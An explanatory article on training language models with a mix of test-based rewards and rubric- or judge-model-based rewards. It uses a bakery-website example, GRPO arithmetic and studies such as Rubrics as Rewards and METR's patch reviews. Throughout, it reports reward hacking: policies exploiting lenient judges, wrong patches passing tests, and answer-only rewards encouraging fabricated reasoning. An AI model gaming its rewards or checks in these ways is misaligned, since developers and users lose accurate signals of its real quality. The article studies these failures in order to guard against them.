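# Combining verifiable rewards with rubric and model-judged rewards to protect qualities that no check measures

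## Rewards from checks, from reward models and from judges

In reinforcement learning, a computer system makes an attempt, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it on large language models that have already learned to predict text, to make them better at particular kinds of work. For some kinds, a short program can supply the reward by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Wolfe's overview, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits it with drastic improvements in what language models can do. Most of what people ask for also has qualities that no such program measures. Researchers disagree on whether adding a score from another model protects those qualities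 or gives the model being trained something new to exploit.

Suppose a language model builds a website where a bakery's customers can order bread to collect from the shop. Tests open the page, press each button and confirm that the order form appears and the menu can be filtered. The tests don't check whether the layout is legible, the wording suits a bakery or the page answers the request. Looking at the page can't replace the tests, because, as Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebGen-R1*, which trained a small model to build websites, a page can look perfect and still have buttons that do nothing.

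### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy. In each round of training, the policy writes several pages for the same request, which differ because it draws each piece of text at random from a probability distribution. A scorer then gives every page a reward. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make pages with higher rewards more probable and those with lower rewards less probable, and the next round starts from the updated policy. In *WebGen-R1*, the policy wrote 16 pages per request and went through 400 updates.

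How hard to push each page up or down is the job of a quantity called the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from 2024 that most of the work on this subject uses, computes it by comparing each response with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of response i. A positive advantage means that the response earned more reward than the group's average. Using the group average also saves money because it replaces a second model, typically as large as the policy, that older methods needed to estimate a baseline (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

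Take four versions of the bakery page, each with four buttons, where the reward is the share of buttons that work.

| Page | Working buttons | Appearance | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | clear | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | text runs across the menu | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | clear | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | plain | 0.0 | −1.51 |

The mean is 0.625, and the standard deviation is 0.415 if we divide by four. Dividing by three, the other common convention, gives 0.479 and shrinks every advantage by the same proportion. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on. Pages 1 and 2 receive the same advantage, although one of them is unpleasant to read.

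The arithmetic affects unscored qualities in two ways. First, every piece of text in a response gets the same advantage, so training makes everything on page 2 more likely, the overlapping text as well as the working buttons. Second, if all four pages pass all their tests, every advantage is zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, note that such groups supply no training signal. Once the policy reliably produces working buttons, it can therefore learn nothing more about layout from this request.

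Many implementations of GRPO also include a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model.

### Checkers, reward models and judges

A checker is a program that scores an output by a fixed rule, and a verifiable reward is one that a checker computes. *WebVibe* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes checkers for websites. A browser running without a screen finds a control by its visible label and clicks it. A navigation check passes only if the click leads to the expected page with the expected heading and the Back button returns the browser to where it started. For filters, search boxes and forms, the wanted items must appear and the others must disappear, so a button that only highlights itself earns no reward.

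Checks like these are easy to run but harder to write, because a visitor could do an enormous number of things on a website. In *WebGen-R1*, Jiang and colleagues considered having an AI agent click through every page during training, but rejected this as too slow, expensive and noisy. They instead used a cruder rule that gives one point if the logs contain no errors. *WebVibe* avoided the agent by planning 31,542 training sites in advance and having a program compile each plan into a list of checks.

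Checkers can reject good work or accept bad work, depending on what they test. Programs that compare an answer with a reference err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, nearly everything these programs accepted in mathematics was correct, but they recognised only 86 to 93% of the correct answers, and 35 to 58% on general science questions, often because an answer came in an unexpected format. A website check that finds a search box by its label could likewise reject a working search box with an unusual label. Software tests tend to err by accepting incorrect code. One persistent attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of repairs to real software.

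A reward model is trained on preference data to give an output a single score. The data consist of pairs of responses, each labelled with the response that a person or another model preferred. This works for any quality on which people have preferences, including layout, but it requires collecting the data. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes assembling 66,000 pairs to train a reward model for helpfulness. A language model compared each pair four times, with the order of the two responses shuffled, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of winners and losers. Balancing length matters because reward models tend to learn superficial patterns such as length, formatting quirks and annotators' habits, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes. Because the model gives only a single score, a developer who learns that page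 2 scored 0.4 can't tell whether the overlapping text or the colour scheme lowered it.

A judge is a language model that scores outputs on written instructions. Many papers call both judges and checkers "verifiers", which obscures the most important difference here. A judge needs no preference data of its own, so developers can apply one to a new quality by describing that quality. For the bakery page, the judge would be a model that can read screenshots. The cost of judging depends almost entirely on the model used. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) estimated that grading 1,000 medical tasks would cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model, and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model. Most of the difference comes from Gemma's lower price per token, though Opus also graded one criterion per call, which is slower and more careful.

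Judges usually err by being too generous. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models on medical and scientific answers. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and popular choice, wrongly credited 19.8% of the scientific criteria and wrongly refused 4.4%. For GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, the figures were 5.5% and 2.4%. Wolfe also lists judges' biases toward longer answers and toward answers that the judge itself produced.

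### Scoring with a rubric

To make a judge's verdicts more specific, developers give it a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt, that the judge marks as met or not met. Often another language model writes the list. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues each prompt got 7 to 20 criteria, which a model derived from a reference answer. A rubric for the bakery page might contain four:

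- The page gives the opening hours for weekdays and for Sunday (weight 3).
- No text covers other text or a picture (weight 4).
- The page explains that customers collect their orders from the shop (weight 3).
- The page contains sections unrelated to the bakery (weight −4).

The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In Plesner and colleagues' version, it is the sum of the weights of all the criteria that the judge marks as met, including negative ones, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose the judge finds that a page gives the opening hours and has clean text, but does not mention collection and includes an unrelated section. The reward is (3 + 4 − 4) / 10 = 0.3. Without the unrelated section, it would be 0.7. A page that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1, and a bad enough page scores below zero.

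Mahmoud and colleagues instead give credit for each negative criterion that the response avoids, and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The same page then scores 7/14, or 0.5, with the unrelated section and 11/14, or 0.79, without it. Gunjal and colleagues arrive at the same arithmetic by phrasing pitfalls positively ("the page contains no unrelated sections"). For a single prompt, the two conventions differ only by a constant factor and a constant shift, and GRPO removes both when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The choice matters when the rubric score is one term in a larger sum, because the unrelated section lowers the score by 0.29 under this convention and by 0.4 under the other.

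Gunjal and colleagues present a verifiable reward as, formally, the smallest rubric, with one criterion, a weight of one, and a program in place of the judge. The formula omits the practical difference, which is that a program applies its rule the same way every time.

### Putting the scores together

A composite reward combines a verifiable reward and at least one other score into a single training reward. In *WebVibe*, for example, a page that fails to load gets zero. Otherwise, half the reward is the share of navigation and widget checks passed, and half is a judge's score for how closely the page resembles reference screenshots.

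If all four bakery pages load and the judge scores their appearance at 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, the same half-and-half sum gives composite rewards of 0.95, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.25. The advantages are then +1.25, +0.05, +0.25 and −1.54. Page 1 is now reinforced much more strongly than page 2, which is the reason for having the judge. But the judge's score also lifts page 3, where half the buttons are dead, above page 2, where everything works.

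Rewards described as composite vary greatly in how much of the reward comes from a judge. In *WebGen-R1* a judge scores screenshots from 0 to 5, while the check for errors and a check that the model wrote out its reasoning in the right format add at most 0.1 each, so the judge determines nearly the whole range of the reward for a page that builds and loads. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on agents that write research reports, uses "composite reward" for a rubric score plus smaller rewards for format, citations and the use of search. The published formula for DeepSeek-R1 sums a reasoning reward, a general reward and a reward for keeping to one language. The reasoning reward comes from rules and applies to mathematics, code and logic, while the general reward comes from reward models and applies to other prompts. As a result, no preference score covers the style of a mathematical answer, even though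 the formula includes both kinds of reward.

Each of these numbers is a proxy reward, a score used in training to stand for the intended quality. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the intended quality stalls or falls. It doesn't require the model to intend anything. Among many sampled pages, a few will score higher than they deserve, the algorithm reinforces those along with the deserving ones, and the next batch contains more of them. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including false positives. Goodhart pressure is the push of optimisation towards outputs where a proxy and its target diverge. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure loses its value once people use it as a target. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that optimising hard against a fixed, imperfect proxy leads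 to reward hacking.

### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

A judged score can go wrong in two ways that need different repairs. The first is judge error, a wrong verdict on a criterion. Suppose the bakery page that scored 0.3 lists only the weekday hours. It should have scored 0, but the judge checked only the first half of the criterion and gave the full three points. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their training runs, and in 32.9% of them the judge had given credit when only one part of a multi-part requirement was met.

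A specification error is an omission from the rubric or the check, and it remains a problem however accurately the judge or program applies the rest. The bakery rubric has no criterion for length, so a page with five screens of accurate, relevant text above the order button scores a perfect 1. The button tests have the same defect more obviously, since they don't check appearance at all.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured judge errors and specification errors separately. To find judge errors, they kept the rubric and changed the judge, comparing the verdicts used in training with those of a panel of three frontier models. To find specification errors, they kept the panel and removed the rubric. In a medical run with the stronger training judge, the panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it graded by the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original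 on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The rubric score was the entire reward, so the experiment doesn't show how a reward that combined rubrics with checks would have behaved. The panel consists of language models, which may miss the same problems as the judges under study. Still, the gap between the panel's verdicts with and without the rubric is too large to blame on careless grading, and a better judge would not close it.

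### The dispute

Supporters and sceptics of judged rewards agree that checks alone leave layout, wording and relevance unprotected. Supporters can cite results such as one reported in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, where a mixture of verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open questions beat either alone. Sceptics reply that a judge is easier to exploit than a test. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, describe rubric judges as often imprecise and fixed throughout training, which gives the policy time to learn their weaknesses. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it feared reward hacking, and in the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1 it used preference scores for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

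Developers can respond in five ways, and many combine several. They can add judged scores, reasoning that a rough score for layout is better than none. They can distrust those scores and limit how much or how long the judge influences training. They can rank the scores, for instance by gating, which counts one score only when a more trusted one is satisfied, so that an attractive page with broken buttons gets no credit for its looks. They can restrain the policy, usually with a KL penalty, so that it drifts less in ways the scores don't measure. Or they can expand the checks so that a program, or a more complete rubric, tests more of what people care about.

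## What happens to qualities that no check measures

All five responses are based on the assumption that training on what a program can check harms what it can't. If a policy produces an ugly bakery page after training, it may once have produced clear pages and lost the habit because the reward didn't measure clarity, or it may never have laid out pages well and training didn't change that. The remedy depends on which happened. Keeping the policy close to its starting point can preserve a quality it already had, but can't add one that was missing.

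Two theoretical results, one from economics and one from AI research, give conditions under which rewarding one quality destroys another. Both require that the qualities compete for something scarce.

### Workers with several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their opening example is a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills on the test.

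In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks at a personal cost, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a commission on measured performance. Suppose there are two tasks, the worker does some of both, and the employer can measure only the first. If that measure is free of noise, the best commission is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the first and second tasks. C₂₂ is the rate at which the second task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which work on the first task makes the second more burdensome. The commission shrinks further when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

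If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete, and the employer should pay a lower commission on the measured task to keep the worker from abandoning the unmeasured one. The best commission can even be negative for a task that the employer values. If C₁₂ is negative, perhaps because pupils who know the basics are easier to teach to reason, a higher commission helps both tasks.

Much of the paper concerns an extreme form of competition, in which how burdensome the work is depends only on the worker's total effort. For example, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. If a job done without any courtesy or attention to detail is worthless, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even when the contractor doesn't mind risk, because any bonus would draw all the effort to punctuality. The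 result also assumes that the contractor will do a moderate amount of work without incentive pay and is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward design to contract writing because in both, people must turn their goals into structures they can implement. The comparison is imperfect because a fixed wage corresponds to a constant reward, from which the policy learns nothing. The closest equivalent to the care a contractor takes without being paid for it is whatever the policy learned before reinforcement learning began.

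### Rewards that leave out part of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) replaces the worker with an optimiser that pursues its reward as far as it can. People value L attributes, but the reward includes only J of them. More of any attribute is better, but a constraint limits what is possible, and at that limit the optimiser can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

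If the process settles on a final state, every attribute the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a rewarded attribute, and increase the reward, so the process would not have settled.

The floor may be tolerable, but the paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which full optimisation ends in disaster. First, for any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a compact set, which means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads somewhere impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Given the first condition, for any level of utility there is a floor low enough that full optimisation ends below that level. This holds for any optimisation algorithm and any choice of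 included attributes, as long as at least one is left out.

One example of this is a system that recommends content. It affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, whose squares can sum to at most 100. When the reward covers only revenue and engagement quality, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Rewarding any other pair of attributes also ends in a loss.

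Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this result. If the optimiser can't alter the omitted attributes, every gain in reward is a real gain. People can also revise the reward at intervals so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most, provided the optimiser wastes nothing and doesn't move too fast for them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the framework to an agent that cares about every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which its objective can still lead to catastrophe.

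### A toy case with two qualities

The following example is illustrative and comes from neither paper. A policy has ten units of effort to divide between correctness, c, and design, s. The true value of its work is √c + √s, so each quality has diminishing returns. If only correctness is rewarded, the policy puts all ten units into it, and the work has a value of √10 + √0 = 3.16. An even split would give √5 + √5 = 4.47.

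The path to that result matters as well. Suppose the policy starts with two units on each quality and leaves six idle.

| Stage | c | s | Reward (c alone) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Idle effort now goes to correctness | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| Design effort goes there too | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

True value rises for most of the run and falls only when training starts to shift effort away from design. Stopping at the second stage would give nearly as much true value as the even split. The overtrained policy is still better than the untrained one, although its design quality is gone.

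Now suppose that each unit of effort put into correctness also adds 0.3 units of design, because tidy code is easier to get right. Rewarding correctness alone then gives √10 + √3 = 4.89, while the best division of effort gives 4.93. When work on the scored quality improves an unscored one this much, the unscored quality hardly needs its own reward.

### What competes in a language model

A language model has no obvious budget of ten units. Some qualities compete, as when an answer of limited length uses its words for checking rather than explaining, or when the fastest version of a program is the hardest to read. But one draft of a web page can have both working buttons and a legible layout without being longer than a draft with only one of them.

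The effect of a small training step depends more on whether the unscored quality tends to accompany the scored one in the policy's own samples. The four bakery pages had advantages of +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51 from the button tests, and appearance scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5. Multiplying each page's advantage by its appearance score and summing gives +0.06. If the four pages were equally likely to begin with, a small update changes the average appearance in proportion to this sum, so the button tests would barely change it. If page 4, where no button works, had looked as good as page 1, the sum would have been −0.54, and the same tests would have pushed the policy towards uglier pages.

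This calculation ignores how an update on one request affects the pages the policy writes for other requests. It still shows that the same reward can erode a quality, leave it unchanged or improve it, depending on what the policy already writes, so theory alone can't settle the question.

### Readability in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known complaint about training on checks alone concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model from January 2025. DeepSeek-AI trained it with two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for correct answers and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. It skipped the usual earlier stage of training the model to imitate example responses. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response.

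*DeepSeek-R1* links these problems to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, chiefly those two. On this account, the model lacked a readable style before reinforcement learning because no earlier stage had taught it to write for a reader, and the reward did not favour readable reasoning. DeepSeek-AI similarly attributes the model's weakness at writing and open-domain questions to training that covered only reasoning tasks.

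One result does suggest competition. When training the successor, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which a program can count. The reasoning became more readable, but the model gave slightly fewer correct answers, as the theory of competing tasks would predict.

Response length is better evidence that training can change a property the reward ignores. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training. Some of that growth was useful, because the model had begun to check its work and try other approaches. Some growth of this kind may come from the algorithm itself. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, cites an analysis that found that GRPO is biased towards longer responses, especially incorrect ones. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small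 model, Qwen3-4B, with a bonus for short answers that counted only when the answer was correct. Its responses were 44% shorter than those of a model trained for correctness alone. Much of the second model's length was therefore avoidable, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it training had added.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Software maintainers' reviews show directly what tests miss, because maintainers decide whether to accept each change to a project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI agents, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR scaled its results to allow for variation in reviewers' verdicts. *Many SWE-bench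 passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that, after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Only some of these rejections concerned unchecked qualities. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem, which better tests might have caught. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality complaints. If so, the models could already write acceptable code but didn't do so by default, which fits neither of the two histories.

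The study compares finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of training on tests, but the differences between models are still relevant. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus had many fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as these models but was substantially weaker on quality. Maintainers' approval rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but that estimate is uncertain, and the difference shrinks to a statistically insignificant 4.1 points when METR counts only models that were the best at their release. A quality that improves more slowly than the test score is still improving. Developers may also have trained some of these models on rewards for quality, which would hide any damage from training on tests.

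An earlier and much smaller METR study, *Research Update* (2025), gives better evidence about cause because it recorded defects separately for patches that passed the tests and patches that failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none ready to accept. Those that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average, about a third of the time the original authors had spent on the whole task.

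| Defect | Share of 11 patches that failed the tests | Share of 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

The patches that passed the tests have about as many documentation and style defects as those that failed. If passing made documentation or style worse, they should have more. This resembles the bakery example where the products summed to nearly zero, in that selecting patches that pass would neither improve nor worsen documentation much. However, four passing patches are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the agent had already finished training when it wrote them.

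Generated code also had defects before verifiable rewards were widely used to train coding models. One earlier study that Kadam cites tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant released in 2021, in scenarios built around high-risk weaknesses, and found that about 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable to attack. Another found problems of style or maintainability in 1,930 of 4,066 solutions by ChatGPT. Both products came before this training was widespread, so it can't have caused their faults. Kadam's own tests of thirteen current models found that maintainability and security rise with general capability, while efficiency does not. Security remains poor, however. On SusVibes, a benchmark built from real software projects, frontier agents wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four tasks in ten.

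### Comparing training runs

Researchers need to measure a quality before and after training to show that a reward damaged it. But only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve.

Some studies compare two rewards without establishing how the model performed before training. *RLPF* (2026) describes runs with the same model, data, random seed and optimiser. After training for correctness alone, 36.6% of the model's correct programs were no faster than a baseline, compared with 15.0% when the reward also covered speed. Rewarding speed evidently helped, but only a comparison with the model before this training could show whether rewarding correctness alone made the programs slower.

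*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes such a comparison. Its runs all started from the same checkpoint of a coding agent and ended with a test on 270 unseen tasks.

| Training | Solved at first attempt | Verification precision | Accuracy on correct alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 35.2% | 26.8 | 60 |
| Correctness only | 39.6% | 28.5 | 64 |
| Correctness and verification | 40.7% | 38.4 | 72 |
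| The full method, with credit for individual tokens | 43.0% | 41.7 | 78 |

Training for correctness alone did not lower either of the other scores. They rose by 1.7 and 4 points, which is small enough that it may be noise. Both scores improved much more when the reward included verification, and the agent also solved more tasks. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the two goals look like complements, at least over this range. A control run with the extra credit shuffled solved 40.0% of the tasks, close to the result for correctness alone, so the gain seems to depend on giving the credit to the right parts of the work.

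Useful habits can also grow during training. *CodeMidas* (2026) compares attempts from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run on coding tasks. The average number of searches and file reads before the agent's first edit rose from 27.2 to 40.1. The share of its code that it had first drafted in its reasoning rose from 0.36 to 0.63, and the number of distinct commands it ran to check its work after the last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53. If the reward depended only on the finished code, as is common in such training, these habits grew without being rewarded directly. They may have grown because reading the surrounding code and testing a change both make a correct patch more likely.

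This suggests that an unscored quality is safest when it helps the policy pass the check. Documentation rarely does, because a program runs equally well without it. Sound reasoning is often the best way to reach a correct answer, but a lucky guess followed by an invented derivation earns the same reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewards for final answers therefore encourage guessing and fabricated reasoning. But how often training favours fabricated reasoning depends on how often guesses succeed, which varies by task. Blind guessing earns the reward half the time on a yes-or-no question, but almost never on a problem whose answer is a six-digit number.

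## The case for adding judged scores to checked ones

A bakery page can pass its button tests without being legible, so supporters of judged rewards propose scoring legibility directly. They accept that the score will be imperfect but argue that it still moves the policy in the right direction, that judges are more reliable when they score specific criteria than when they rate a whole answer, and that checks in the same reward limit the damage when the judge is wrong. The first two claims have better experimental support than the third.

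### A rough score where the checks give none

Once all four bakery pages pass every button test, the policy can learn nothing more from the tests on this request. If a judge also scores the pages' appearance and gives the same 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 as before, the advantages become +0.96, −1.35, +0.96 and −0.58, and training can continue on layout. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these advantages are the same whether the judge's score makes up half the reward or a tenth of it.

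This division also magnifies trivial differences. If the judge had given the pages 0.81, 0.79, 0.80 and 0.80, the first two would have received advantages of +1.41 and −1.41, even though a gap of 0.02 may not reflect a real difference between the pages.

A judge can be wrong about many individual pages and still be useful. Suppose it awards one point for pages where no text covers other text, and gives that point to a clean page with probability h and to a faulty page with probability f. Clean pages then score h − f points more than faulty ones on average, compared with one point more under a perfect judge. With h = 0.95 and f = 0.20, the difference is 0.75, so the signal is weaker but still favors clean pages. If h equals f, the judge is useless, and if h is below f, training rewards the policy for making faulty pages. Statisticians call h − f Youden's J, and Plesner and colleagues cite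 theoretical work in which training with noisy rewards behaves differently above and below a threshold in J.

The calculation assumes that every faulty page is equally likely to fool the judge. If some feature of a page makes this more likely, the policy can learn to produce that feature instead of a good layout. Experiments that add random errors to a reward therefore test only the favourable case, in which no feature makes an error more likely. In one such experiment, which Plesner and colleagues summarise from their earlier work, flipping up to 20% of the results of coding tests lowered the trained model's average score by at most about one point.

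Their newer experiments use real judges, whose mistakes aren't random. They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks, using a different judge in each run to score answers against the rubrics. Three frontier models that had supplied no training rewards then graded the results. Averaged over the three fields, the 8-billion-parameter model improved 95% as much with Gemma 4 26B as its judge as it did with the best judge tested. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer choosing a judge in advance might do worse.

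Training with some judges made policies worse. The smallest policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, ended well below its starting score when the judge was LFM2 24B, which agreed least with the frontier models. Qwen3 8B also ended below its starting score when the judge was its own original version, although that judge's agreement with the frontier models was respectable. The claim that an imperfect judge is better than none therefore holds only for judges above some standard, and agreement measured before training doesn't fully identify them. These runs show that a policy can learn from a cheap judge. Because the rubric score was the whole reward, they don't show whether that score protects a quality while a checker rewards something else.

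A judged criterion also supplies no training signal when no sampled response meets it, as Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation*. If the policy never writes a page that explains how customers collect their orders, every page gets the same score of zero on that criterion. A judged score is therefore better suited to strengthening a quality that appears in some samples than to introducing one that is missing from all of them.

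### How Rubrics as Rewards works

The best-known test of the second claim, that criteria are easier to judge than overall quality, is *Rubrics as Rewards*. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, wanted to extend reinforcement learning to medical and scientific questions whose answers can't simply be matched against a key. They assembled about 20,000 prompts in each field. They used GPT-4o or o3-mini to write rubrics from reference answers and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

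One prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is a cautious first dose of about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria, the right formula and the cautious dose. Three important criteria cover the reason for correcting the acidity only partly, the steps of the calculation, and accurate use of the patient's data. An optional criterion covers the meaning of one laboratory value, and a pitfall criterion covers recommending the full dose without warning of the risks.

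Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which generated 16 answers to each prompt for GPT-4o-mini to judge. They compared two ways of combining the criteria.

In explicit aggregation, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9. For the bicarbonate question, the weights total 5.3. An answer that gives the formula and the cautious dose, avoids the pitfall and explains nothing else scores 2.9/5.3, or 0.55. An answer that meets every criterion except the cautious dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. The second answer earns more even though it leaves out what the doctor needs to know. Fixed weights make the score easier to interpret, but Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that such weights can be brittle and hard to tune.

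In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge can decide that a missing dose matters more than several missing explanations, but the rating doesn't show how the judge reached it. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall.

### What the gains consist of

The headline figures compare implicit aggregation with a judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Implicit aggregation did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to about 26% would count as 31%.

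The gains on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond were measured differently. GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers and also supplied the training rewards, so some of the 31% gain could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Physicians wrote the criteria, which limits this problem but doesn't remove GPT-4o-mini's biases in applying them. On GPQA-Diamond, a program extracted the chosen letter and compared it with the answer key, using GPT-4o only when extraction failed. The 7% gain is smaller but more trustworthy. It shows that training on judged criteria can improve answers that a program can check, which is the reverse of protecting a judged quality during training on checks.

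A smaller experiment separates the rubric from the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer, with no rubric | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
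| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and giving it a rubric written without one raised it by 8.1. A rubric written using the reference raised it by 12. Showing the judge a good answer therefore gave much of the benefit of a rubric in this experiment. The weakest rubric method beat rating against a reference by 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts, which is too small a difference to support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that even this method is significantly better.

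They also tested judges without training a policy. On about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, they paired an answer that practitioners had approved with an edited version intended to be worse, and asked judges of several sizes to score both. With a rubric, judges of every size more often scored the approved answer above the edited one, and small judges improved the most. This is good evidence that a rubric helps a judge notice deliberately added defects, but the faults that a policy develops under optimisation may be harder to spot.

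The trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench with the full rubrics and 34.9% with only the essential criteria, so the less essential criteria evidently helped. Removing the labels that distinguish essential from optional criteria raised the score to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Covering more qualities seems to have mattered more than ranking them correctly, at least when the final test also counts many criteria. Training with a fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, produced weaker models than training with rubrics written for each prompt.

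All these rewards came from a judge alone. Gunjal and colleagues support using rubrics for what programs can't check, but they didn't combine a rubric with a checker.

### Checks as an anchor

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, combines checked and judged scores to train a model that imitates a computer environment. The model predicts what the environment would return, given the session's history and an agent's latest action, such as a terminal command. A program can check some of the predicted output, such as the result of a calculation. It can't easily check the rest, because a process number or timestamp need only be plausible and a web search could return many different pages.

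A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, where quality means complete without being padded. Multiplying the mean by five gives a score between 5 and 25. A subset of the training data also has code that checks the prediction and returns 0 or 25. The Qwen team combines the judged and checked scores in a 9:1 ratio, and calls the checks an objective anchor that effectively reduces reward hacking.

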